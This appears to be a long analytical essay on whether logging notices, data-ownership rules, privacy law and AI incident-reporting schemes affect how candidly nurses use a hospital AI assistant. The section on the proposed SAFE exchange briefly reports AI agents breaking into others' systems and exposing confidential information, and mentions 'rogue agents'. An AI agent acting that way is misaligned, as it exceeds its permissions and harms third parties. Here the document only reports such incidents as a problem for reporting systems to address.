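Survey researchers have studied such promises for decades because people often refuse to answer questions about income, sex or crime. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger assurances of confidentiality did not generally improve response. When the survey asked for sensitive information, however, stronger assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement.

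When the subject is harmless, a long assurance of confidentiality can put people off. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) describes three experiments from 1992 in which people were less willing to take part in a survey when its assurance was more elaborate. They seemed to conclude that difficult or embarrassing questions were coming. Similarly, a nurse who has to read four paragraphs about confidentiality before asking about a drip rate may start to suspect that asking is risky.

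The evidence on timing suggests that a promise of confidentiality shouldn't be saved for the moment when a nurse is about to admit something. In a 1986 telephone survey, people who were reminded about confidentiality partway through skipped more questions than people who weren't, though the difference was significant only for questions about income. The reminder may have drawn attention to the risk just before the question where it mattered most.

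A more impressive promise doesn't necessarily help. When the Census Bureau tried a highlighted assurance signed by its director, no more people returned their forms than with the standard wording. A letter from the hospital's chief executive might also make little difference.

People also have to believe the promise. In a 1984 survey, almost three-quarters of respondents thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more willing to be interviewed. Of those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nobody could guarantee the promise. After a publicity campaign in Camden, New Jersey, about three in five residents recalled hearing that the law protects census answers, but those who knew this were not significantly more likely to cooperate. The researchers suspected that they should have asked whether people believed it. Similarly, a hospital that checks only whether its nurses have read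 the notice won't find out whether they believe it.

All this research is about surveys run by strangers, who usually can't promote or dismiss the person answering. A nurse has more to lose than a survey respondent, so a believable promise might matter more to him, but he also has more reason to doubt it.

### A sense of control

People may disclose more when they feel in control of what happens to their answers, even when this puts them at greater risk. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) invited 132 students to fill in profiles for a new campus website. They told half the students that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. The second group's answers were less likely to become public, yet these students answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in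 the first group.

Brandimarte and colleagues think that leaving publication to chance made students feel less in control. In a follow-up with 200 students, those in the random condition reported less control and more worry about privacy. Students whose profile might never appear wrote about as much as the others in answer to the open-ended questions, which counts against the explanation that the uncertainty led them to make less effort.

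A third study gave some participants direct control over publication. Researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, for publication in a research bulletin. Some were told that any answer they gave could be published. Others could tick a single box to allow publication of all their answers, or a separate box for each one. Students with a box for each answer disclosed the most, and those with no box the least. Everyone with a single box ticked it, including students who were also asked to release their age, gender and country of birth, which made them easier to identify.

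A hospital could use this result to encourage its nurses to report more errors without protecting them any better. It could let them tick boxes and adjust settings while the ward manager kept the same access as before. The nurses would probably feel safer and might admit more, but the file they were adding to would be just as dangerous to them.

More practical forms of control don't always work like this. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) used a chatbot to interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, which some might have wanted to hide. Two of the three groups were told beforehand that they could edit the transcript before submitting it. One of these groups edited without help. The other had help from an AI that marked names, dates, employers and other identifying details, and suggested vaguer wording.

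| | No editing | Editing without help | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message, final version | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details through editing | None | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |
| Words per message | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 |

Answer quality did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people in all three felt about equally comfortable. Those who edited without help made few changes, mostly to fix typos, add information or change an answer. Being able to edit did not by itself make people more open or more careful.

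If editing removed 41.2% of the identifying details in the AI-assisted group and left 0.107 per message, there were roughly 0.18 per message before editing, already fewer than in the group that couldn't edit. Knowing that an AI would check the transcript may have made people more careful from the start, or the difference may be due to chance.

Participants removed names and dates without making their answers less useful, which is encouraging for a hospital. But they had no employer reading the transcript and no mistake to hide. A nurse who could edit the log might delete any mention of the late dose, and removing his name from the text would do little to protect him if the log stored his login. The hospital also needs the time of the dose and the patient's identity to work out what happened.

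### What the law requires

Whatever the effect on candour, many employers have to tell workers something. The rules differ in how much.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the employer has to tell workers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems | That it will use a high-risk AI system on or with them; it must tell them and their representatives before it starts |
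| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 13 | Has applied since May 2018 | Who controls the data, why and on what legal basis, who receives it and how long they keep it |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 52-c | In force since May 2022 | That it may monitor their phone, email and internet use |

In the EU, an employer's duty to describe the log comes mainly from the GDPR, the general privacy law, which applies to records about identifiable employees whether or not the AI counts as high-risk. Article 26(7) doesn't include this duty. Under the GDPR, an employer may name categories of recipients instead of individuals, and may give the criteria for deciding how long it keeps the data instead of a fixed period. It must tell people before using the data for a new purpose. A hospital that collected logs to check the assistant would have to tell the nurses before using the logs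 for appraisals, and telling them would not by itself make the new use lawful.

New York's law covers private employers with a place of business in the state, so it wouldn't apply to a city hospital. The employer has to give new staff a written notice, get them to acknowledge it and post a copy where staff can see it. The notice has to warn that their communications may be "subject to monitoring at any and all times", but the employer doesn't have to disclose who will read them or rule out any use of them. Fines start at $500 for a first offence and rise to $3,000 for a third.

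The signed acknowledgement could itself discourage reporting. Mayer cites a 1978 experiment in which asking people to sign a consent form reduced participation in a survey, and those who refused to sign were also more likely to skip questions. But new employees can't easily refuse, and when they talk to the assistant a year later, they may not be thinking about a form they signed along with a dozen others on their first day.

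### Two notices for the nurse

The hospital could put either of these hypothetical notices on the assistant's opening screen:

> The hospital may monitor conversations with this assistant.

> The assistant stores your questions, its answers and your overrides under your name for 12 months. Only two safety pharmacists can read them. The hospital will not use them for appraisals, and may use them for discipline only if someone caused harm on purpose. A court can order the hospital to hand them over.

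The short notice discloses the record but contains no promises. A nurse has to guess who reads the record, and he may well guess his manager. In the experiment by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, people who imagined that managers could see monitoring data were more anxious about it. The survey research suggests that the notice would have little effect on routine questions about drip rates but might discourage awkward ones.

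The longer notice should elicit more awkward questions and admissions if nurses believe it. Singer and colleagues' results suggest only a small gain, and the detail might alarm people who had never thought about being disciplined. The hospital could reduce that risk by putting one sentence on the screen, such as "Only the safety pharmacists can read this", with a link to the rest.

The line about courts may put some nurses off, but the promise would be misleading without it. The General Medical Council couldn't make promises on the courts' behalf either. A nurse who discovers the omitted exception may wonder what else the hospital left out.

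A notice can also suggest what to do instead of typing. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about a tool that estimates how easily a post could identify its writer. The researchers concluded from the stories participants wrote about the tool that such a warning should come with ways to reduce the risk or get help elsewhere, so that people don't censor themselves unnecessarily. These were imagined reactions, but the hospital could easily follow the advice by adding the safety pharmacist's phone number to its notice, so that a nurse who didn't want to type a question could still ask it.

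No experiment has compared two such logging notices for a workplace AI. A hospital could do so by showing them on different wards and counting voluntary reports as well as questions to the assistant, since nurses who stop using the assistant may be reporting errors by phone instead.

### When the hospital breaks its promise

The longer notice does more damage if it turns out to be false. Nurses who believed it will have typed things they would otherwise have left out, so the file is worse for them than if the hospital had promised nothing. They may also stop believing the hospital's other promises, including those that protect people who report incidents.

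As an invented example, suppose nurses admit 20 mistakes a month to the assistant with no promise and 22 with one, a gain of 24 admissions over a year. Then a manager breaks the promise by using the log to discipline someone, and admissions fall to 12 a month. That is eight fewer than with no promise, so the hospital loses the year's gain in three months. The survey research supports a small gain from a promise, but nobody has measured the drop after an employer breaks one.

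The history of the US census offers some indirect evidence. The Census Bureau used to give companies a second copy of its forms to keep for their records. In December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the St. Regis Paper Company had to hand its copies to the Federal Trade Commission, although the law protected the ones it had sent to the bureau. According to a 1963 account that Mayer cites, the ruling lowered businesses' confidence in the system. Congress extended the protection to the companies' copies within a year.

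A hospital could make the same mistake with its AI log. It might let only two pharmacists read the assistant's log but forget that a nurse's questions are also in his mailbox or in a copy the security team downloaded. A nurse who learned that his manager had read the mailbox copy wouldn't care that the hospital had kept its promise about the log itself.

Distrust can also outlast a correction. In 2000 the Census Bureau's director apologised for the bureau's part in the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Senior staff had cooperated and supplied tabulations, although it remained unclear whether they had illegally revealed individual records. The bureau had previously claimed to have protected Japanese Americans' confidentiality, and it had to correct documents that gave this impression. Mayer could not tell whether the affair still affected people's trust, but some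 people were still concerned about it more than fifty years later.

It can be hard to win people over with better rules, as West Germany found with its census. After protests and more than a thousand lawsuits, its constitutional court suspended the 1983 census, mainly because the plans for releasing the data did not protect confidentiality well enough. Parliament passed a more detailed law in 1985, and the census went ahead in 1987, but some groups still campaigned against it. The protesters objected to what the government might do with their answers, and no known breach had prompted the protests.

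A hospital that isn't sure it could refuse a manager's request for the log should therefore promise less. It could tell nurses that the safety pharmacists normally read the log, that a manager may ask to see an entry, and that the hospital will tell the nurse before agreeing to show it. This would reassure nurses less than a ban on disciplinary use, which would be more useful if an outside rule or agreement enforced it. But the hospital could still keep the weaker promise when a manager first asked for an entry.

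## Do rules on who owns and may use the records restore candour?

A hospital's promise not to use the assistant's log for discipline is easier to believe if someone outside the hospital can enforce it. Data ownership rules could make outside enforcement possible. These are the laws, contracts and agreements that determine who controls a record, who may read it and who may profit from it.

It's unclear what "ownership" of an AI log means, though. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that when an employer's AI absorbs what workers know, the result is jointly produced, because the workers' expertise is mixed with the organisation's data and its duties to clients. The nurse typed the question about the drip, the hospital paid for his time and for the assistant, and the question concerned a patient. It's more useful to ask who should hold each of several powers over the log.

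| Power over the log | What the nurse could do with it | The trouble if he alone held it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See what others might hold against him | The log also describes patients and colleagues |
| Correct | Add that he had weighed the patient himself | He could rewrite what happened |
| Delete | Remove an embarrassing question | Investigators might lose proof of the assistant's fault |
| Sell | Earn money from his know-how | He would be selling facts about patients |
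| Allow AI training | Stop the assistant from learning his methods | It might go on making errors he had corrected |
| Allow use in discipline | Keep his manager from using the late dose against him | Nobody could act on reckless conduct |

Candour probably depends most on who may read the log and for what purpose. A hospital could own the log in every commercial sense and still be forbidden to open it for appraisals. A nurse's right to sell his data would not protect him from a manager who could read it.

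In the United States, the employer usually starts with nearly all of these powers. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) explain in *Labor as Capital* that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work, and that state privacy laws often exclude such data. They also cite an OECD survey in which 90% of the US firms that collected data on their workers said workers could not opt out.

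### Workers share less once they know an AI can learn from them

*Labor as Capital* comes closest to testing whether ownership affects what people reveal, though it studies expertise rather than mistakes. The three economists wanted to know whether workers would withhold their know-how if they learned that an employer could use records of their work to train an AI to do the same job.

In early 2025 the economists recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work, such as answering customers or filing expense reports. Half saw a version that also explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees. The economists then asked participants what they would be willing to share with their employers.

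Those who had heard about the training were more likely to refuse to document their work in detail. They also seemed more reluctant to accept extra monitoring or hand over private messages and AI prompts, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was even smaller for recorded demonstrations of their skills. An index averaging all five kinds of refusal was 35% higher in the informed group. Among people with work-relevant material in private messages or in prompts on their own AI accounts, the informed group was 6.38% less willing to share any of it.

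About 60% of the sample said they had such prompts on accounts outside work. This roughly indicates how much work-related AI use employers can't see, but it doesn't show that people used those accounts because they feared being logged. Many might have preferred their own chatbot.

All these answers were statements of intent. The economists also asked participants for permission to train an AI survey-taker on that day's answers, which was a real decision for people who earn money from surveys. Nearly everyone agreed, and the informed group was only 3% less willing.

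A later draft, dated March 2026, has a stronger result. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the draft's study of 971 Prolific workers, half of whom saw a video explaining that AI can be trained on records of people's behaviour, including their own survey responses. The researchers offered the workers a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the video, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Refusing meant giving up real money, so this is better evidence than a stated intention. The video also named the data the workers were asked to hand over, which may be why the gap was so much wider than in the first experiment.

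In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same reluctance with material that people had just produced. They gave 61 professionals a realistic problem from their own field. Human resources staff, for example, had to handle an employee's private complaint about a manager. An AI then turned each person's answer, reasoning and chats with simulated coworkers into reusable instructions. Of the 31 people told that human professionals would use the instructions, 30 agreed to share them, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would use them.

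Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 87% released their written reasoning but only 65% released their conversations. The group was so small that this gap could be chance, but the reasons people gave are familiar. One person described conversations, which make up most of an AI log, as "more unpredictable and less controlled" than finished work.

Participants in Song and colleagues' study said they would be more willing to contribute, whether to a person or an AI, if rules barred the use of their material in performance evaluations or as grounds for replacing them. Being able to review, restrict or withdraw a contribution later mattered more to those sharing with an AI than to those sharing with a person. But the researchers asked participants what would make them more willing, rather than varying the rules, and most people will say yes to an extra safeguard.

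None of these participants had an error to admit, so the studies are weak evidence about whether the nurse would hide his late dose. They are more relevant to his explanations. When he tells the hospital that he overrode the warning because he had weighed the patient, he is reporting a fault and also sharing some of his professional judgement. If he thinks the hospital will use such explanations to build an assistant that reduces the need for nurses, he has a reason to keep them short. A ban on disciplinary use wouldn't remove that reason, because it has nothing to do with blame.

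### Why owning your own data can leave you worse off

About 70% of the informed workers in the first experiment liked the idea of owning their work data individually and selling it if they chose, according to the draft's text, though its chart shows 64%. Fewer than half favoured collective ownership, in which colleagues decide together. But collective ownership does better in Cullen and colleagues' mathematical model of the two arrangements.

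The model has one firm and several workers over two periods. In each period the firm and the workers bargain over pay, and then the workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal. Whatever they reveal in the first period trains an AI. In the second, this AI can do some work in any position the firm leaves empty, so the firm needs each worker less and can pay less.

The parties can't agree on a fair price at the start because the firm can't write a contract for knowledge it doesn't yet know the worker has, and because neither side can commit to next period's wage.

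A made-up example shows how the results arise. Three equally skilled workers each produce 100 a period and receive half of what the firm gains by employing them. The AI can learn everything it needs from any one of them. The table shows each worker's pay in the second period if everyone shared all their knowledge in the first.

| Who owns the data | A weak AI that produces 40 in an empty position | A strong AI that produces 120 |
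|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 30 | 0 |
| Each worker | 30 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 50 | 60 |

When the firm owns the data and has a weak AI, employing a worker adds only 60 to what the AI would produce alone, and the worker gets half of that. Workers who expect this will hold back in the first period, even if it makes them less productive. If holding back costs them nothing, they reveal nothing. The firm then loses the first period's output, the workers lose their pay for it, and the AI has nothing to learn from. Even the firm would then do better to commit to not training an AI on the records.

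Individual ownership ends the withholding. A worker who falls out with the firm now takes his data with him, so sharing more can never weaken his own position, though it does weaken his colleagues'. If he refuses to sell, the firm can train the same AI on the other two workers' data, so his own data are worth nothing to it. The same is true of each worker, and all three end up with 30 or nothing. When workers know different things, each has something to sell and the loss is smaller.

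With collective ownership, the firm can't get any worker's data unless it reaches a deal with the whole group. No worker's contribution undercuts the others, so they can all share what they know, and they and the firm can split the gains from the strong AI.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the workers stay united. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the most skilled may want a larger share, and that it may be hard to establish legal ownership of data that workers create with the firm's equipment. In the model, the group also has great power because the firm has neither workers nor data if talks fail, and few hospitals face a union with that much power.

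The model leaves out embarrassment and dismissal, so it can't be used to predict how ownership would affect admissions of error. Still, individual control could backfire in a similar way when records contain mistakes. Suppose a hospital can't open a nurse's log without his consent. After a patient is harmed, the nurses who did nothing wrong release their logs to clear themselves. Each release makes it harder for the next nurse to refuse. One who does refuse looks guilty, although he may only have wanted to hide a basic question about drips. The ward could avoid this by agreeing that nobody may release a log for disciplinary purposes, but an innocent nurse would then lose his best defence.

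### US law protects the report, not the log

A law can restrict what anyone may do with a record, whoever owns it. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for safety reports. A hospital can collect accounts of errors and send them to a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body listed by the federal health department. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, so patients' lawyers and the state boards that discipline nurses generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. A judge can release it in a criminal case, but only after inspecting it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

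An AI log probably doesn't qualify for protection. The Act excludes medical records, other original records of the patient or provider, and any information that exists separately from the safety reporting system. Sending a copy to a Patient Safety Organization doesn't make the original privileged. The nurse's AI assistant creates its log while he is treating patients, and the hospital would have the log whether or not anyone reported an error. If a law also required the hospital to keep the log, it would be even harder to argue that the log existed only for safety reporting. A pharmacist's written analysis of the log, made for the Patient Safety Organization, is much more likely to be protected.

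Whether an admission is protected can therefore depend on where the nurse writes it. If he writes in the hospital's reporting form that he gave the ten o'clock dose at midnight, a court may never see it, but if he types the same words to the assistant, they may be ordinary evidence. A hospital could add a button to the assistant that opens the protected form, so that nurses at least have the choice when they want to say something. The hospital would have to explain that pressing the button doesn't erase what they have already typed.

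The Act also forbids a hospital to punish someone for making a report in good faith. This protection doesn't cover the error itself, so a manager who learns of the late dose from the patient's chart can still discipline the person who gave it.

### Europe restricts the purpose

In Europe, the GDPR covers the log itself. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose, such as safety, may not use it for an incompatible one. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the employer has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, its relationship with the person, and the possible consequences for them. Using a safety log for appraisals looks hard to justify on those criteria, since someone could lose their job. But the employer applies the test first and a regulator or court reviews it later, so it is less reassuring than a flat ban.

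The GDPR also gives the nurse some of the powers people associate with ownership. He can ask for a copy of the data about him. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can also find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted his data, though not usually which employees did so. The nurse could use this right to check whether the hospital was keeping its promise. If he learned that the pharmacists had opened his log twice in a year, both times to investigate the assistant's faults, he might stop worrying about it.

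His right to correct the record is narrower. In 2017 the same court ruled that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, but that he couldn't use that right to fix wrong answers after the exam. By the same reasoning, the nurse could correct a log entry that attributed someone else's override to him, but not one that accurately showed his own mistake. He also can't insist on deletion when the hospital must legally keep the log or needs it for a lawsuit.

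### Works councils and unions

Few nurses would take a hospital to court over what a log is used for, but in Germany an elected works council can negotiate its permitted uses for everyone before the system is switched on. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

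This power doesn't reach every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser with their private accounts. One reason was that the employer couldn't see what employees typed, so the tool didn't put them under pressure of being monitored by their employer.

But an assistant that the hospital itself provides, with a log it can export, would very probably need the council's agreement. The ruling gives staff a say over the tool that keeps a record for their employer but does not cover their private accounts. An employer that wanted to avoid negotiating might be tempted to let staff use their own chatbots instead, and the people overseeing AI learn least under that arrangement.

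Even an agreement with the council may not keep records out of court. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a foundry worker who was paid for a shift, although video from the gate apparently showed him leaving before it started. The court decided that judges can generally consider openly recorded footage of deliberate misconduct even if the employer didn't fully comply with data protection law, and that a works agreement can't by itself exclude such evidence. German nurses could therefore rely on an agreement to stop routine checks of their logs, but not to protect someone accused of cheating the hospital.

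Britain is considering a weaker version. The government has committed to making workplace surveillance technology subject to negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives, "with a view to agreement", according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Workplace monitoring technologies consultation*. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*. The consultation's definition of monitoring technology is broad enough to cover an AI log, since it includes digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers and their activities.

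BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* describes options ranging from guidance or a statutory code of practice to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing some kinds of monitoring. Employers who ignored that duty might have to pay affected workers a "protective award". Even under the legal duty, British nurses would be consulted but could not veto the monitoring. Consultation might still help, because a hospital would have to decide in advance who will read the log in order to explain this to staff representatives.

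### Reporting systems for AI incidents

Rules inside one hospital aren't enough to let other hospitals know that the assistant uses outdated weights. Someone has to tell them what the nurse noticed, and the hospital then faces the same problem as the nurse on a larger scale, because a regulator or competitor could use a record of its failures against it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that designers of such systems have to make. The table applies them to NASA's aviation reporting system and to the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of technology companies proposed in August 2026.

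| Design choice | NASA's aviation system | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots and other aviation staff to NASA | Member organisations to SAFE |
| Type of incident | Safety | Security |
| How far the danger has gone | Mostly hazards and near misses | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, with deadlines for members |
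| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it removes the names | SAFE, in confidence |
| What happens afterwards | Warnings, a public database and a newsletter | Shared security advice, some of it public |

The first choice, between learning and accountability, constrains most of the others. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because people won't volunteer reports to a body that can fine them. They suggest building separate systems. A hospital could do this by letting safety pharmacists read the assistant's log and sending patients' complaints to a different office with the power to investigate staff. Wei and Heim also favour several reporting channels, since different people notice different incidents. They cite research in an emergency department where staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families identified some that staff had not.

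SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as a model and promises to focus on learning rather than blame. Members would have to report when an AI agent broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, even if they thought it was running in a simulation. They would send a confidential first report within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

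They would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, identities and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Axios says the alliance is betting that the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough. Pilots who report to NASA get confidentiality and limited immunity, so SAFE would copy aviation's recorders and reports without the same incentive to disclose.

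Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once strayed into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. He reported it to NASA because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial stake in the outcome. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Its participants would run it, and governments could only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, so that the company whose system failed can't alone decide whether publication is safe.

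A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of rogue agents. He added that controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar even if the pilot reports nothing, while the public learns about most AI failures only when the company chooses to disclose them. Accascina conceded the point but said SAFE would at least create a common record. Confidentiality alone may not bring in many reports, because a company, like a pilot who is unlikely to be caught, has little reason to admit a failure that nobody else would discover.

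SAFE would also do little to protect individual employees. Its members are organisations, so keeping a report confidential among them wouldn't stop a member from disciplining the engineer whose prompts it kept as evidence.

### Removing names is not enough

Removing names from a log seems to avoid this negotiation. Some of the professionals in Song and colleagues' experiment wanted their names removed. One was happy to share what she had written as long as her name wasn't attached.

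On a hospital ward, however, the remaining details can quickly identify someone. Suppose 60 nurses use the assistant, and an entry without a name shows a question about a potassium drip at 3.10 a.m. on 4 May. The ward manager can see from the roster that four nurses were on duty, and only one of them had a patient on potassium. If the hospital published only the month, many more of the 60 nurses could have asked the question, but the pharmacist couldn't look up the patient's weight or check which version of the assistant answered. The air traffic manager who received reports without times or positions had the same difficulty.

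People can also be identified from their wording. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models real people's Reddit posts and asked them to infer traits such as age, occupation and where the writer lived. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Commercial anonymisation software didn't reliably prevent this, because a turn of phrase or a mention of the local tram can be as revealing as an address. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a manager would have an easier task than the models did, since he would be choosing among a few dozen people whose emails he already had.

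Removing names is still worthwhile, because it stops casual browsing and shows that anyone who identifies a nurse did so on purpose. It works best alongside a rule against trying to identify nurses. The hospital could also leave the names with a gatekeeper, as some airlines do.

### Does protection let careless people off?

A patient the nurse has harmed might object to all these rules. If the hospital can't use the log against the nurse, it may leave a dangerous nurse at work and hide the evidence from the people he hurt. The auditors of the US air traffic programme made a similar complaint about controllers.

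US privilege answers part of this objection because it protects what people write about an event for safety purposes, but not the original evidence. The patient's lawyer can still obtain the chart and question the nurse under oath. If the nurse would not have written a frank report without protection, then in principle the privilege takes away no evidence the patient would otherwise have had.

That argument is weaker for an automatic log, which would exist anyway. If a rule kept courts from seeing it, a patient might lose the only proof that the nurse had dismissed a warning in four seconds, or that the assistant had given the nurse the wrong figure for the dose. This is a good reason to restrict employers' use of the log but let courts order its disclosure. The nurse would still have some reason to hold back, but less, because few errors lead to a lawsuit and he sees his manager every day.

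How much protection is left will depend on how the exceptions are worded. Some employers might want to go further than a just culture and punish negligence too, but that exception would remove most of the protection. Negligence in law means failing to take reasonable care, and a lawyer could say that of almost any wrong dose. A nurse who read the exception carefully would conclude that the promise covered only mistakes that weren't really his fault, which are the ones he was least afraid to report.

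Some dangerous conduct isn't reckless either. Suppose the pharmacists notice that one nurse dismissed 40 dose warnings in a month, each too quickly to have read it. He may be exhausted, or the assistant may have raised so many false alarms that he no longer looks. The hospital has to be able to step in, and it can do so without disciplining him, by changing his shifts, retraining him or fixing the alarms. If he kept dismissing warnings unread after that, few of his colleagues would think it unfair to call his conduct reckless.

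His ward manager shouldn't make that judgement, since a manager who suspects recklessness could then open any log to look for it. A small panel with a member chosen by the nurses could decide instead, on evidence that the pharmacists bring. Some careless nurses would escape punishment. In return, the hospital would hear about more of the mistakes that the log can't show, though nobody has yet measured how many more.
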